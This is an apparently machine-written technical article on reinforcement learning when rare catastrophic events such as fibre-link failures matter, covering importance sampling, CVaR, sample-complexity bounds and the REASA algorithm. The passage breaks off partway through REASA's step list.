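# Reinforcement learning with rare catastrophic events in networks, communication and control

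## Rare significant events and how reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control a system by trial and error. The program observes the system, takes an action, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. Researchers have used it to dispatch elevators, schedule jobs, manage supply chains and play backgammon at championship level.

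Reinforcement learning has difficulty when the outcomes that matter most rarely occur. A fibre-optic link may carry traffic for years before something severs it, and if the network has no spare route, the cities beyond the break lose their connection. A robot may cross rough ground safely for days until a gust rolls it over. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) study such problems in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*. In their main experiment, each network link fails about once in four years.

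A rare significant event is an event with a small probability but a large effect on the expected result of a policy, the rule by which a controller chooses its actions. Simulation researchers usually require only a small probability. Frank and colleagues also require a large effect, because many infrequent events barely change the expected result. Whether a physical event is significant can depend on the policy as well as on the hardware. In a network laid out as a tree, with exactly one path between any two cities, a single broken link cuts the network in two, and undelivered traffic brings heavy penalties. If the planner has built spare routes, the same break may have almost no effect.

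### States, rewards and the value of a policy

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the system is in some state s, the controller picks an action a, and the system moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a) and yields a reward r. The Markov property requires the state to contain everything about the past that is relevant to the future. For a network planner, the state might include which links exist, how full they are and which are down. An action might build a link or add capacity to one, and the reward is revenue minus costs and penalties.

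A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of choosing each action a in each state s. Control engineers call a policy a feedback controller, and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses the two terms interchangeably.

Rewards arrive over time, so the theory needs a way to add them up. The return is the discounted sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a delay of fourteen steps cuts the weight of a reward roughly in half. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s when the controller follows π from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

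V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The value of a state equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the policy's choices and the randomness in the environment.

Suppose a link earns a reward of 1 on every normal day. Each day it fails with probability 0.001, which makes that day's reward −10,000, and a crew repairs it overnight. With γ = 0.95 and no failures, the value would be 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. With failures, the expected daily reward is 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 10,000 = −9.001, and the value drops to about −180. If the reward on a failure day were −1 instead of −10,000, the value would be 19.96. The failure is equally rare in both cases, but it is a rare significant event only with the larger penalty, which changes the value substantially.

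### Evaluating a policy and improving it

*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, 2009), a master's thesis that extends the joint paper, distinguishes two tasks. In policy evaluation, the learner works out how good a given policy is. In control, the learner has to find a better policy, ideally the best one.

If the transition probabilities were known, evaluation would only require solving the Bellman equations, which are linear in the unknown values. Usually they are not known, and the learner has to work from observed transitions. Temporal-difference learning corrects the estimate for a state after every step, moving it towards the observed reward plus the estimate for the next state:

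V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here α is a small step size. In the toy case, suppose α = 0.1 and the estimate has settled at 20, the value of a link that never fails. A normal day leaves the estimate unchanged, since 1 + 0.95 × 20 − 20 = 0. A day with a failure produces an error of −10,001 and lowers the estimate to about −980, far below the true value of −180. The estimate does eventually converge to the true value if the step sizes shrink suitably.

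Control uses the results of evaluation. If taking a different action in some state and then following the current policy has a higher expected return than following the current policy from the start, switching to that action cannot lower the value of any state. Many algorithms therefore alternate between the two tasks, evaluating the current policy for a while and then shifting it towards the actions that look best.

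Policy-gradient methods take a more direct route. They give the policy adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and change them after observing an action a in state s and the return G that followed:

θ ← θ + α G ∇log π(a|s; θ)

The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more probable. A large positive return moves the policy far in that direction, and a negative return moves it the other way. Averaged over many runs, these steps follow the gradient of the expected return.

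Rare events are easier to handle in policy evaluation than in control because the values to be estimated stay fixed. During control, every change to the policy alters those values and may also alter how often catastrophic events occur.

### External, action-dependent and unmodelled events

External events strike whatever the controller does. Frank and colleagues restrict themselves to these and split the transition probabilities in two:

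p(s′|s, a) = (1 − ε) f(s′|s, a) + ε g(s′|s)

With probability 1 − ε, the system follows its normal dynamics f, which respond to the action. With small probability ε, it follows g, which does not depend on the action. The formal definition sets three conditions on a set of rare-event states: normal dynamics never lead into the set, the environment can force the system into it, and the value function computed from f alone differs greatly from the true one in at least one state. The definition does not specify how large this difference must be. A controller cannot prevent external events, but it can limit their harm, for example by choosing a route on which a gust of wind does less damage.

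Action-dependent events become more or less likely depending on the controller's choices. A vehicle that follows too closely raises its chance of a collision, and an operator who runs a power line near its limit raises the chance of losing it. Because ε then depends on the policy as well as the surroundings, failure statistics gathered under one policy may be wrong for the next. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) treats an extreme case, in which random variation in an agent's own actions causes the catastrophe. The probability of such an event depends on a long chain of choices, each conditional on the ones before, so no single variable in the environment controls it.

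Unmodelled events are those that nobody has put into the model or the simulator. Frank rules them out by assuming that the designer knows both the set of rare-event states and their true probabilities. That is a strong assumption for real equipment. Even for failures that everyone expects, Frank and colleagues anticipate that learning the true probabilities from data would be difficult in practice. An event with probability zero in the simulator will never occur, however long the simulation runs.

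Real incidents often mix these categories. A storm is external, but the damage it does to a grid depends on how heavily the operator had loaded the lines. The storm may also trip a protection device in a way no engineer foresaw.

### Simulators and live systems

A controller can learn in a simulator or on the live system. Frank notes that most applications use software simulators as black boxes that generate samples. A failure in a simulator wastes only computing time, and the designer can reset the system, repeat a run or make the simulated wind blow harder. However, the controller will also learn from any errors in the simulator's model.

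Learning on the live system removes that dependence and exposes the learner to real events, including ones nobody modelled. But the rare events then occur only at their natural rate, and each one does real damage. The learner also needs to explore by trying actions that currently look inferior, in case they turn out better. On a running network or a moving vehicle, this exploration can itself cause an accident.

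Model-free reinforcement learning, which learns a policy without building a model of the system, needs a great deal of data, and Schoellig and colleagues say it does not inherently guarantee stability or safety. They also describe offline learning, which uses a fixed set of recorded data. This avoids risky experiments, but ordinary operating logs contain rare failures only as often as they naturally occur, so the data may include none.

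### Importance sampling

A designer who controls a simulator can make failures common and then correct for having done so. Importance sampling draws events from an altered distribution and reweights them so that the estimate still refers to the true one. The altered distribution q is the proposal distribution. If p is the true distribution and h(x) is the quantity to be averaged, the method rests on one line of algebra:

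Σ h(x) p(x) = Σ h(x) [p(x)/q(x)] q(x)

The left side is the average of h under p. The right side is the average, under q, of h multiplied by the weight p/q. An outcome that is a hundred times more frequent under q than under p gets a weight of one hundredth. Many texts trace the method to neutron physics. For example, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) credits Kahn's 1949 work on neutron transport with laying the method's foundations.

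If the simulated link in the toy case fails on half of all days instead of one in a thousand, a failure has weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and a normal day has weight 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. The weighted average is still 0.5 × 0.002 × (−10,000) + 0.5 × 1.998 × 1 = −9.001, but the standard deviation of a single day's sample falls from about 316 to about 11.

The best proposal draws each outcome in proportion to its probability times the size of its effect. For the toy link, it simulates a failure on about 91% of days. In general, finding this proposal requires knowing the average that the simulation is meant to estimate, so practical methods approximate it as they run. Frank and colleagues do this by adjusting a single failure probability during learning.

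A poor proposal can give a worse estimate than plain sampling. The proposal q must be non-zero wherever p and h are both non-zero, or the estimate misses part of the answer. If q makes an important outcome much rarer than it is under p, the few samples of that outcome carry very large weights, and the variance may be infinite. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) constrain their proposals to keep the variance finite in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, but they caution that finite variance does not guarantee stable results with a fixed number of samples.

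Long sequences add another difficulty because the weight of a whole run is the product of the weights of its steps. In the altered toy simulation, ten normal days in a row have a combined weight of about 1,014. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses such products to evaluate a robot policy that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs. Its proposal distribution mixes in some ordinary scenarios so that no scenario has zero probability.

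When a rare event depends on the controller's actions, the designer has to change the controller's behaviour as well as its environment. Yang and colleagues obtain the proposal by perturbing the weights of the original model. They tested the method on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, using events as rare as one in a billion. In the settings where they could best check the answer, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain simulation for the same computing effort on events with probabilities below one in ten million.

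### Averages, bad tails and limits on cost

Importance sampling improves the estimate of the objective without changing the objective. Sometimes the objective is unsuitable, because an operator may not be willing to accept one ruinous day in exchange for a thousand slightly better ones.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost over a specified worst fraction of outcomes. Suppose a controller produces 100 equally likely outcomes, of which 95 have zero cost, four have a cost of 10 and one has a cost of 1,000. The mean cost is 1,040/100 = 10.4. The CVaR for the worst 5% is the average of the five highest-cost outcomes, 1,040/5 = 208. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) uses the same calculation for any finite sample, and notes that CVaR becomes the ordinary mean when the fraction is 1 and the worst-case cost, here 1,000, as the fraction shrinks to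 zero.

Many papers define CVaR as the expected cost given that the cost reaches a threshold, the value at risk. With discrete outcomes that shortcut can fail badly. In the example the 5% threshold is zero, every outcome reaches it, and the formula returns 10.4. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, also give a form that remains valid in such cases. For a cost L and a worst fraction τ:

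CVaR = minimum over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/τ }

Setting t = 0 gives 10.4/0.05 = 208, and no other t gives a smaller value. Notation varies, but a "95% CVaR" usually means the average over the worst 5%.

Changing the objective to CVaR does not supply the missing data. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) point out in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* that only a small share of the samples describes the far tail. If the outcome costing 1,000 does not occur in a sample of 100 and one costing 0 takes its place, the estimated CVaR is 8 instead of 208. Mulumudi and colleagues prove that when costs are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are not vanishingly rare, a single observation can reverse which option looks best, even when the true gap between the options is clear.

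Under an expected-cost constraint, the learner maximises expected reward among the policies whose expected discounted cost stays below a limit d. Because cost is kept separate from reward, the designer does not have to decide how much revenue one outage is worth. But the limit applies to the average, so individual runs may exceed it by any amount, and Schoellig and colleagues class such constraints as soft.

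A controller that always costs 10.4 has the same expected cost as the one in the example, so either both satisfy an expected-cost constraint or both violate it. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead constrains CVaR, the average cost over the worst outcomes. If the average over the worst 5% is limited to 50, the steady controller passes at 10.4 and the other fails at 208.

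## Why standard learning fails when the costly outcome is rare

A limit on CVaR protects an operator only if the learner has some evidence about the worst outcomes. When those outcomes are rare, learning can fail in three ways. The data may contain no examples of them. The data may contain some examples, but so few that each policy update is mostly noise. Or the learner may know the odds perfectly and still choose a policy that risks a catastrophe, because that policy has the highest expected return. More simulation helps with the first two problems but not the third, which comes from the objective.

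### Missing data

Suppose an accident has probability p in each trial, and a learner counts k accidents in n independent trials. The natural estimate of p is k/n. A single trial has variance p(1 − p), so the estimate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error:

relative standard error = √((1 − p)/(np))

A hundred trials bring this down to 10% when p = 0.5, but about ten million are needed when p = 0.00001. When p is small, the expression is close to 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of accidents. Accuracy of 10% therefore requires about a hundred accidents, regardless of the number of uneventful trials. A fibre link that fails once every four years would take 400 years to fail a hundred times, but a network of a hundred such links would produce that many failures in four years, provided the links are similar enough to pool their data.

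Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, applied this kind of arithmetic to self-driving cars. They calculated that estimating a fatality rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, requires observing 96 deaths. (A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so this is nearly the same requirement as a 10% standard error.) At the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that means about 8.8 billion miles of driving, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 400 years running day and night at 25 miles per hour. Safer cars would take even longer to test, because there would be fewer deaths per mile.

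If no accident occurs, k/n and its estimated standard error are both zero, even though the learner can't be certain that p is zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, point out that the standard formula for confidence bounds fails in this case. A usable upper bound is the value of p at which n trials without an accident would have a probability of 0.05. That probability is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting it to 0.05 gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, the bound is p ≈ 3/n.

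By the rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After ten thousand trials without a failure, the rate could still be as high as one in 3,300. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who report series of more than 30 patients without complications. By the same reasoning, Kalra and Paddock found that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

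Both formulas assume independent trials and a constant p. Successive seconds of network traffic are correlated, and ten thousand of them from one calm afternoon contain almost no information about storms. The formulas also ignore prior knowledge. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor objects that the RAND calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. The contributor argues that any developer would take precautions that justify some confidence in a vehicle before it drives, and the contributor's group calculates how much accident-free driving adds to that confidence. Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the data needed. If industry records already give the rate at which fibres break, a network planner only needs to learn what a break costs, and can simulate as many breaks as that requires.

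This can severely affect a learner's choices. Suppose a controller can take a shortcut. Each use earns a reward of 1, but with probability 0.00001 it also causes an accident with a penalty of 1,000,000. The average reward per use is 1 − 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = −9, so the controller should avoid the shortcut and get 0.

Suppose many learners each try the shortcut 10,000 times. Each has a 0.99999 to the power 10,000, or about 0.905, chance of no accident. About 90% of the learners record an average gain of 1 and prefer the shortcut. Most of the others have one accident and record an average of −99, so they correctly avoid the shortcut but overestimate its loss elevenfold. The average over all the learners is −9, so the estimate is unbiased, but no individual learner's estimate is close to −9.

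Making the right choice takes fewer trials than measuring the accident rate accurately. With 300,000 trials, only about 5% of learners have no accident, and one accident is enough to make the shortcut look bad. But a learner that does not know the accident probability p cannot tell whether 300,000 trials without an accident are enough. The shortcut is worth taking only if p is below one in a million, and by the rule of three, supporting that requires three million trials without an accident. On a live system, the learners that prefer the shortcut will keep taking it until an accident happens, on average after 100,000 uses.

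### Noisy updates and the curse of rarity

Even after rare outcomes appear in the data, the learner still has to use them to update its estimates and policy. For the toy link, with a fixed step size of 0.1, each failure pushes the temporal-difference estimate far below the true value of −180. The estimate then closes 0.5% of the remaining gap to 20 on each normal day. Its long-run average is −180, but its median is about −16 and it is too high on about 70% of days, so anyone who used it on a random day would probably undervalue a spare route.

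Policy gradients have a similar difficulty. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) warned that extremely improbable corner cases could make the gradient's variance so high that learning ends in a bad policy. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, formalized this concern as a theorem. The curse of rarity is their term for safety-critical events being so rare, among so many variables, that most of the available data contain very little information about them. They note that in self-driving perception tasks, ordinary data often outnumber safety-critical data by more than a million to one, while the usual rebalancing methods can handle ratios below about a thousand to one.

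The theorem compares two ways of estimating a gradient. Let Y be the gradient computed from one training sample, and let p be the probability that a sample is critical. The ordinary estimator averages Y over n samples. The rare-only estimator replaces the gradient of every normal sample with zero and still divides by n. Liu and Feng make two assumptions:

- Zero average: the gradients of normal samples cancel out, so that E[Y; normal] = 0. (The notation means that only normal samples contribute to the average.)
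- Equal size: for each component Yₖ of the gradient, E[Yₖ²; critical] = p E[Yₖ²]. In other words, squared gradients are on average as large among critical samples as among all samples.

Under these assumptions, both estimators have the correct mean, but the variance of the ordinary estimator is at least 1/p times that of the rare-only estimator.

The proof takes a few lines. Write m for the mean of one gradient component and q for its mean square. For a single sample, the ordinary estimator has variance q − m². The rare-only estimator has the same mean m, because of the zero-average assumption, and a mean square of pq, because of the equal-size assumption. Its variance is therefore pq − m². Since p is at most 1, m² is at least pm², and so

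pq − m² ≤ pq − pm² = p(q − m²)

Averaging over n samples divides both variances by n and leaves their ratio unchanged.

Liu and Feng say that variance grows exponentially with rarity. This is correct but easy to misread, because they define rarity as r = −log₁₀ p, so the factor 10ʳ is just 1/p. For an event with probability 0.00001, r is 5 and the factor is 100,000. Making the event ten times rarer makes the factor ten times larger.

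Liu and Feng infer from the theorem's ratio that the ordinary estimator gets noisier as the event becomes rarer, provided that the variance of the rare-only estimator does not shrink at the same pace. They expect that variance to change little. Under the equal-size assumption, though, the rare-only variance is at most pq/n. If gradients keep the same typical size q as the event becomes rarer, that variance falls in proportion to p, while the ordinary variance hardly changes and the gradient the learner is trying to find shrinks. Because a variance cannot be negative, m² is at most pq, so the relative standard error of the ordinary gradient is at least √((1 − p)/(np)), which is the expression for counting accidents. Finding the direction of improvement to within 10% therefore still takes at least as many samples as measuring the accident rate to within 10%.

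The equal-size assumption is plausible at the start of training because, Liu and Feng argue, gradients then depend mostly on the network's random initial parameters. They do not consider the assumption strictly necessary in practice. It fits poorly when the rare outcome carries a very large penalty, because policy gradients scale with the return. For the toy link, failures account for more than 99.99% of the mean squared daily reward. If the gradients follow the same pattern, nearly all of their noise comes from failures, and removing normal days barely reduces it. Such unequal gradients also make it hard to choose a step size.

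Discarding normal data biases the result unless that data contributes zero on average, and the bias equals the discarded contribution. The average is zero if the controller's actions don't affect the return in normal conditions, because the updates towards and away from each action then cancel. Liu and Feng consider a safety test in which a learned model steers the surrounding traffic to challenge the car under test. Ordinary driving usually provides no information about how to do that, so their dense reinforcement learning method can train on the critical states alone.

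Training only on accidents can make a controller too cautious to do its job. A car trained only on near-crashes, for example, could learn to stay parked. With the shortcut, normal uses contribute about +1 to the average and accidents about −10, so leaving out the normal uses changes the total from −9 to −10, which does little harm. If the accident probability were one in ten million, accidents would contribute only −0.1 and the shortcut would be worth taking, at +0.9 per use, but a learner trained only on accidents would still avoid it.

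Discarding normal samples also does not produce any of the rare, critical ones. If each sample is critical with probability p = 0.00001, a batch of 4,000 has a 96% chance of containing none. In that case, the estimate based only on critical samples is exactly zero and the policy does not change.

### Do evolution strategies escape the problem?

An evolution strategy improves a policy without computing a gradient. It tries several variants of the policy's parameters, ranks them by their results and draws new variants from near the best ones. In *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events*, Ecoffet, André and colleagues (2021) tested whether using an evolution strategy makes learning less sensitive to rarity, with opportunities for reward as the rare events.

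An agent meets possible partners one at a time. Each partner is open to cooperation with probability p, and otherwise the meeting yields nothing. Cooperative partners invest between 0 and 15 and accept the agent only if it invests at least as much as they do. The first agreement ends the episode, so the agent benefits from being selective. The best possible payoff is 50, which the agent gets by investing 10 and waiting for a partner who also invests 10.

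Ecoffet and colleagues compared CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that tries 14 variants per generation for one episode each, with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method that limits the size of each policy change. They tested PPO with a small neural network and with a large one of about 134,000 parameters, and ran each setting 24 times for 200,000 episodes. When every partner was open to cooperation, the methods achieved similar median payoffs: 47.6 for CMA-ES, 47.0 for PPO with the large network and 45.6 for PPO with the small one. When only one partner in ten was open to it, CMA-ES still averaged 46.2, while PPO fell to 35.7 with the large network and 24.9 with the small one. Many of the small-network policies had learned to accept any partner.

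Ecoffet and colleagues attribute the difference to the many PPO updates in which most steps bring no reward and hence little gradient information. They conclude that direct search of this kind is invariant to rarity, but this result depends on their episode limit of 100/p steps, which gives a full episode about 100 meetings with willing partners whatever the value of p. PPO updates after every 4,000 steps, which include about 4,000 such meetings at p = 1 but only 400 at p = 0.1. The evolution strategy needs no more episodes when events become rarer, but the episodes get longer, so the total number of simulated steps grows roughly as 1/p. The experiment also stops at p = 0.1, far above the probabilities of serious accidents.

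Rare disasters are also harder to learn about than rare rewards. In the shortcut example, the agent is rewarded for the dangerous choice every time nothing goes wrong, whereas an uneventful meeting in this experiment gives it no reward and so does not favour any action.

Suppose an evolution strategy scores each policy on one episode with 1,000 chances to take the shortcut. A policy that always takes it has an expected score of −9,000, but in the 99% of episodes without an accident, it scores 1,000 and beats a policy that never takes it. Ranking the policies makes this worse because it ignores the size of a loss. A loss of a million from an accident puts a policy in last place, but a loss of 1 might have done the same. The search therefore moves towards the dangerous policy, which wins almost every comparison.

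Applying the 100/p rule would correct the ranking by giving each episode ten million chances to take the shortcut. The dangerous policy would cause about 100 accidents and lose about 90 million, give or take 10 million, so it would almost never win. But a generation of 14 such policies would need 140 million simulated uses and cause about 1,400 accidents. The invariance applies to disasters only if each evaluation is long enough to include many of them, so the sample requirement remains.

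### When the objective accepts the risk

Suppose the shortcut saves 20 per use instead of 1. Its expected value is then 20 − 10 = 10 per use, so a learner that knows the odds exactly will take it every time. Over 100,000 uses, it saves two million and causes, on average, one accident with a loss of a million. This choice maximizes expected value, but whether it is acceptable depends on whether the operator can absorb the accident.

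Discounting can make a catastrophe count for even less. At γ = 0.95, a loss of a million that comes 300 steps later reduces the return by only about 0.2. An agent that maximises expected return would accept that loss, even if it were certain, in exchange for a gain of 1 now. The usual remedy is a discount factor closer to 1, which makes the learning problem harder.

There is still a good case for maximizing expected return. Over many independent uses, the operator's average return is close to the expected return. In ten million uses of the more profitable shortcut, about 100 accidents occur, with a standard deviation of 10, and the net gain is 100 million, give or take 10 million. An operator who refuses every such gamble gives up that gain.

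Avoiding a visible risk can also leave a larger one in place. *The Enemy of Good* compared deaths under early and late introduction of highly automated vehicles. Waiting for significant safety gains did not lead to fewer long-term deaths in any of the conditions it explored, and in some cases waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. A regulator who looked only at the worst crashes of automated cars would overlook the deaths that human drivers cause during the wait.

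Expected return can also accommodate an aversion to risk, if the designer averages a utility instead of the money itself. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, describe a standard example, entropic risk. It gives an outcome X the utility (1 − e^(−βX))/β and then converts the average utility back into an equivalent sure amount:

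ρ(X) = −(1/β) log E[e^(−βX)]

A positive β means aversion to risk, and as β approaches zero, ρ approaches the ordinary mean. For the shortcut that saves 20, β = 0.000001 gives a sure equivalent of about +2.8 per use, so the shortcut remains worthwhile. Raising β fivefold, to 0.000005, changes the equivalent to about −275. The choice of β therefore determines whether the shortcut appears worthwhile, and few engineers could set β with confidence.

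This sensitivity is also part of the case against expected return. Expected return weighs a rare catastrophe by the product of its probability and its cost, and often neither is well known. The shortcut that saves 20 is no longer worthwhile if the accident is twice as likely or twice as costly as the designer believed. An accident that bankrupts the company should have a larger penalty, as defenders of expected return can argue, but the designer must then put a number on ruin or on deaths, and the learner will trade that number against small daily savings without limit.

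The argument about averages also weakens when the uses are not independent or when the first accident ends the operation. A fleet does not spread its risk across cars that all have the same software fault, and a grid operator will not experience enough national blackouts for their costs to average out.

A designer can apply CVaR once, to the total return, or at every step, to the rewards still to come. Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, note that the one-time version may let a controller enter catastrophic states as long as the risk of the total remains acceptable. The best action under this version can depend on past rewards as well as the current state. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, add that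 it generally lacks a Bellman equation and may lead to time-inconsistent policies, in which a plan that is optimal today may no longer look optimal tomorrow. The step-by-step version keeps a Bellman equation and is more cautious, sometimes excessively.

### How many samples a tail objective needs

Changing the objective also worsens the shortage of data. Researchers have recently quantified this in an idealised setting where a simulator can produce the next state for any state and action. With S states, A actions, discount factor γ and an allowed error of ε, learning a policy that maximises expected return takes on the order of SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

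For step-by-step CVaR over the worst fraction τ, Deng and colleagues proved that SA/((1 − γ)⁴τ²ε²) samples are enough. An error in an estimated probability can distort the CVaR up to 1/τ times as much as it distorts the mean, and the number of samples grows with the square of that factor. Their lower bound, the number that any algorithm needs in the hardest cases, grew only as 1/τ. Mortensen and Talebi have since proved a lower bound that grows as 1/τ², although it rises more slowly with the time horizon. So when τ is small, the number of samples needed grows as 1/τ², and moving from the worst 10% of outcomes to the worst 1% multiplies it by about a hundred. When τ is at least γ, the objective is close to an ordinary average and the extra samples are no longer needed.

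Practical methods also waste data. According to *Return Capping* (2025), policy gradients for CVaR usually discard every run outside the worst fraction, which at the 1% level means 99 runs in 100. The discarded runs include the most successful ones, and losing them can slow learning considerably, according to *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026).

Step-by-step entropic risk requires even more samples. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) showed that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the horizon 1/(1 − γ). In October 2026, Bahrami and colleagues reduced the exponential factor in the best known upper bound from e^(2|β|/(1−γ)) to e^(|β|/(1−γ)), which matches the exponential part of the lower bound. With rewards between 0 and 1, β = 1 and γ = 0.95, the factor falls from about 2 × 10¹⁷ to about 5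 × 10⁸. These figures apply to the hardest problems the theory allows, and a typical problem may need far fewer samples.

At the extreme, a designer might ask for the policy with the best possible worst case. Mortensen and Talebi proved that no finite number of samples can guarantee a good answer for every such problem. In their proof, a starting state leads with probability p to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and otherwise to a state that gives no reward. The worst-case value of the starting state is γ/(1 − γ) if p is exactly 1, or 19 at γ = 0.95, but it drops to 0 if p is slightly below 1. After N samples that all lead to the good state, the learner cannot rule out that p is below 1 but close enough to 1 to make those samples likely.

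Deng and colleagues showed that the worst-case objective requires only a finite number of samples if every possible transition has a probability of at least p_min. With S states and A actions, about SA/p_min samples are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors. This number does not depend on the allowed error ε, because the learner only has to observe each possible bad transition once. For p_min = 0.00001, the learner needs on the order of 100,000 samples for every combination of state and action.

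## A telecommunications backbone whose fibre links fail

A designer who can set the failure rate in a simulator does not have to wait for failures to occur at their natural rate. Frank and colleagues used this control in REASA (rare-event adaptive stochastic approximation), a learning algorithm they introduced in the 2008 paper that defined rare significant events. REASA estimates the value of a fixed policy, adjusting the failure rate as it learns and reweighting every observation to compensate. They tested REASA mainly on a planner that runs a fibre backbone between ten North American cities.

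### One adjustable failure rate

REASA uses the mixture of normal dynamics f and rare-event transitions g, with an event probability ε(s) that may vary by state. In the simulator, the designer replaces ε(s) with a sampling rate ε̂(s) and leaves f and g unchanged. The altered mixture is the proposal distribution q.

Because normal dynamics never lead into a rare-event state, the next state shows whether f or g produced it. The unknown f and g then cancel out of the ratio p/q, and the importance-sampling weight w has only two possible values:

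- After a rare event, w = ε(s)/ε̂(s).
- After a normal step, w = (1 − ε(s))/(1 − ε̂(s)).

(The 2008 paper prints this rule with the current state where the next state belongs. The algorithm in Frank's thesis has it right.) The corrected temporal-difference update multiplies the target by the weight:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[w(r + γV(s′)) − V(s)]

The value of a state is the sum of two contributions. T(s) is ε(s) times the average of r + γV(s′) after a rare event, and U(s) is 1 − ε(s) times the same average after a normal step. When both are positive, the optimal sampling rate is the rare event's share of the total:

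ε*(s) = T(s)/(T(s) + U(s))

In a one-step example, a rare event with probability 0.001 brings a reward of 10,000, and otherwise the reward is 1. Then T = 10 and U = 0.999, so the value is 10.999 and the optimal rate is 10/10.999, or about 0.909. At that rate, a rare event has a weight of about 0.0011 and a normal step has a weight of 10.999, so the weighted reward is 10.999 in both cases. Every sample therefore equals the true value, and the standard deviation falls from about 316 to zero.

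If the rare event has a reward of −10,000, T is −10 and the formula gives 1.11, which is too large to be a probability. REASA therefore uses |T|/(|T| + |U|), which is again 0.909. The weighted outcomes are now −10.999 and +10.999, with a standard deviation of about 6.3. No other sampling rate does better, because the smallest achievable variance is 4|T||U| when the two contributions have opposite signs. The estimate still needs about 2,500 times fewer samples than plain simulation for the same accuracy.

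### The zero-variance distribution and ASA

The same idea extends to a state with many possible successors. If rewards are never negative, a designer who could alter every transition probability would choose

p*(s′|s) = p(s′|s)[r(s, s′) + γV(s′)]/V(s)

Under p*, the weight is V(s)/[r(s, s′) + γV(s′)]. Multiplying this weight by the target r(s, s′) + γV(s′) gives V(s) whichever state comes next, so p* is the zero-variance distribution. Like any ideal proposal, it depends on the unknown quantity being estimated, here the value function.

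REASA's ancestor escapes the circle by learning both together. Ahamed, Borkar and Juneja (2006), in *Adaptive importance sampling technique for markov chains using stochastic approximation*, proposed an algorithm called ASA (adaptive stochastic approximation) for Markov chains, which are processes with random transitions and no actions. (A fixed policy turns a Markov decision process into one.) ASA estimates J(x), the expected total cost from state x until the chain reaches a terminal state. After each simulated transition from x to y, it does two things:

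- It moves J(x) towards the observed cost plus J(y), multiplied by the true probability of the transition and divided by the probability used in the simulation.
- It resets the simulation probability of that transition to the true probability times (cost + J(y))/J(x), keeps the result above a small floor δ, and rescales the probabilities out of x so that they sum to 1.

ASA uses the weight of one transition at a time, which avoids the noisy products of weights that earlier adaptive methods computed over whole paths.

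Ahamed and colleagues tested ASA on two queues in series, estimating the probability that 12 customers accumulate before the system empties. The true probability is 1.47 × 10⁻¹¹. ASA estimated this with 500,000 transitions in about half a second. Two other methods, which also started from the natural probabilities, had not converged after two hours. When those methods started from a distribution chosen to make the queues overflow, one of them was faster than ASA for 12 customers. But at 150 customers, where the probability is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵⁹, ASA took ten minutes, the faster of the other two methods took 47 minutes, and the slower one did not converge within two hours.

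Zero-variance sampling can steer a simulation away from the rare event, because it favours transitions in proportion to their contribution to the quantity being estimated, and these are not always the dangerous ones. Ahamed and colleagues found this in a network of five queues, where they estimated both the probability of an overflow before the network empties and the average time until an overflow. For the probability, the learned distribution reached an overflow in about 28 transitions, compared with about 2,400 under the natural probabilities. For the average time, it took about 13.6 million transitions, because the sampling favoured states far from overflow, which have the longest time still to run. Estimating the overflow probability with ASA and converting it into an average time worked better.

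ASA also requires the designer to know every transition probability and be able to alter each one, and costs can never be negative. It stores an estimate for every state, and the five-queue network has about 3.2 million states when the overflow threshold is 50 customers.

### REASA step by step

REASA requires the list of rare-event states, their true probability ε(s), and a simulator with an adjustable event rate. It treats the rest of the simulator as a black box. The version that stores one value per state starts with arbitrary values, a sampling rate of one half everywhere, and T and U at zero. It then repeats these steps:

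1. Choose an action according to the fixed policy.
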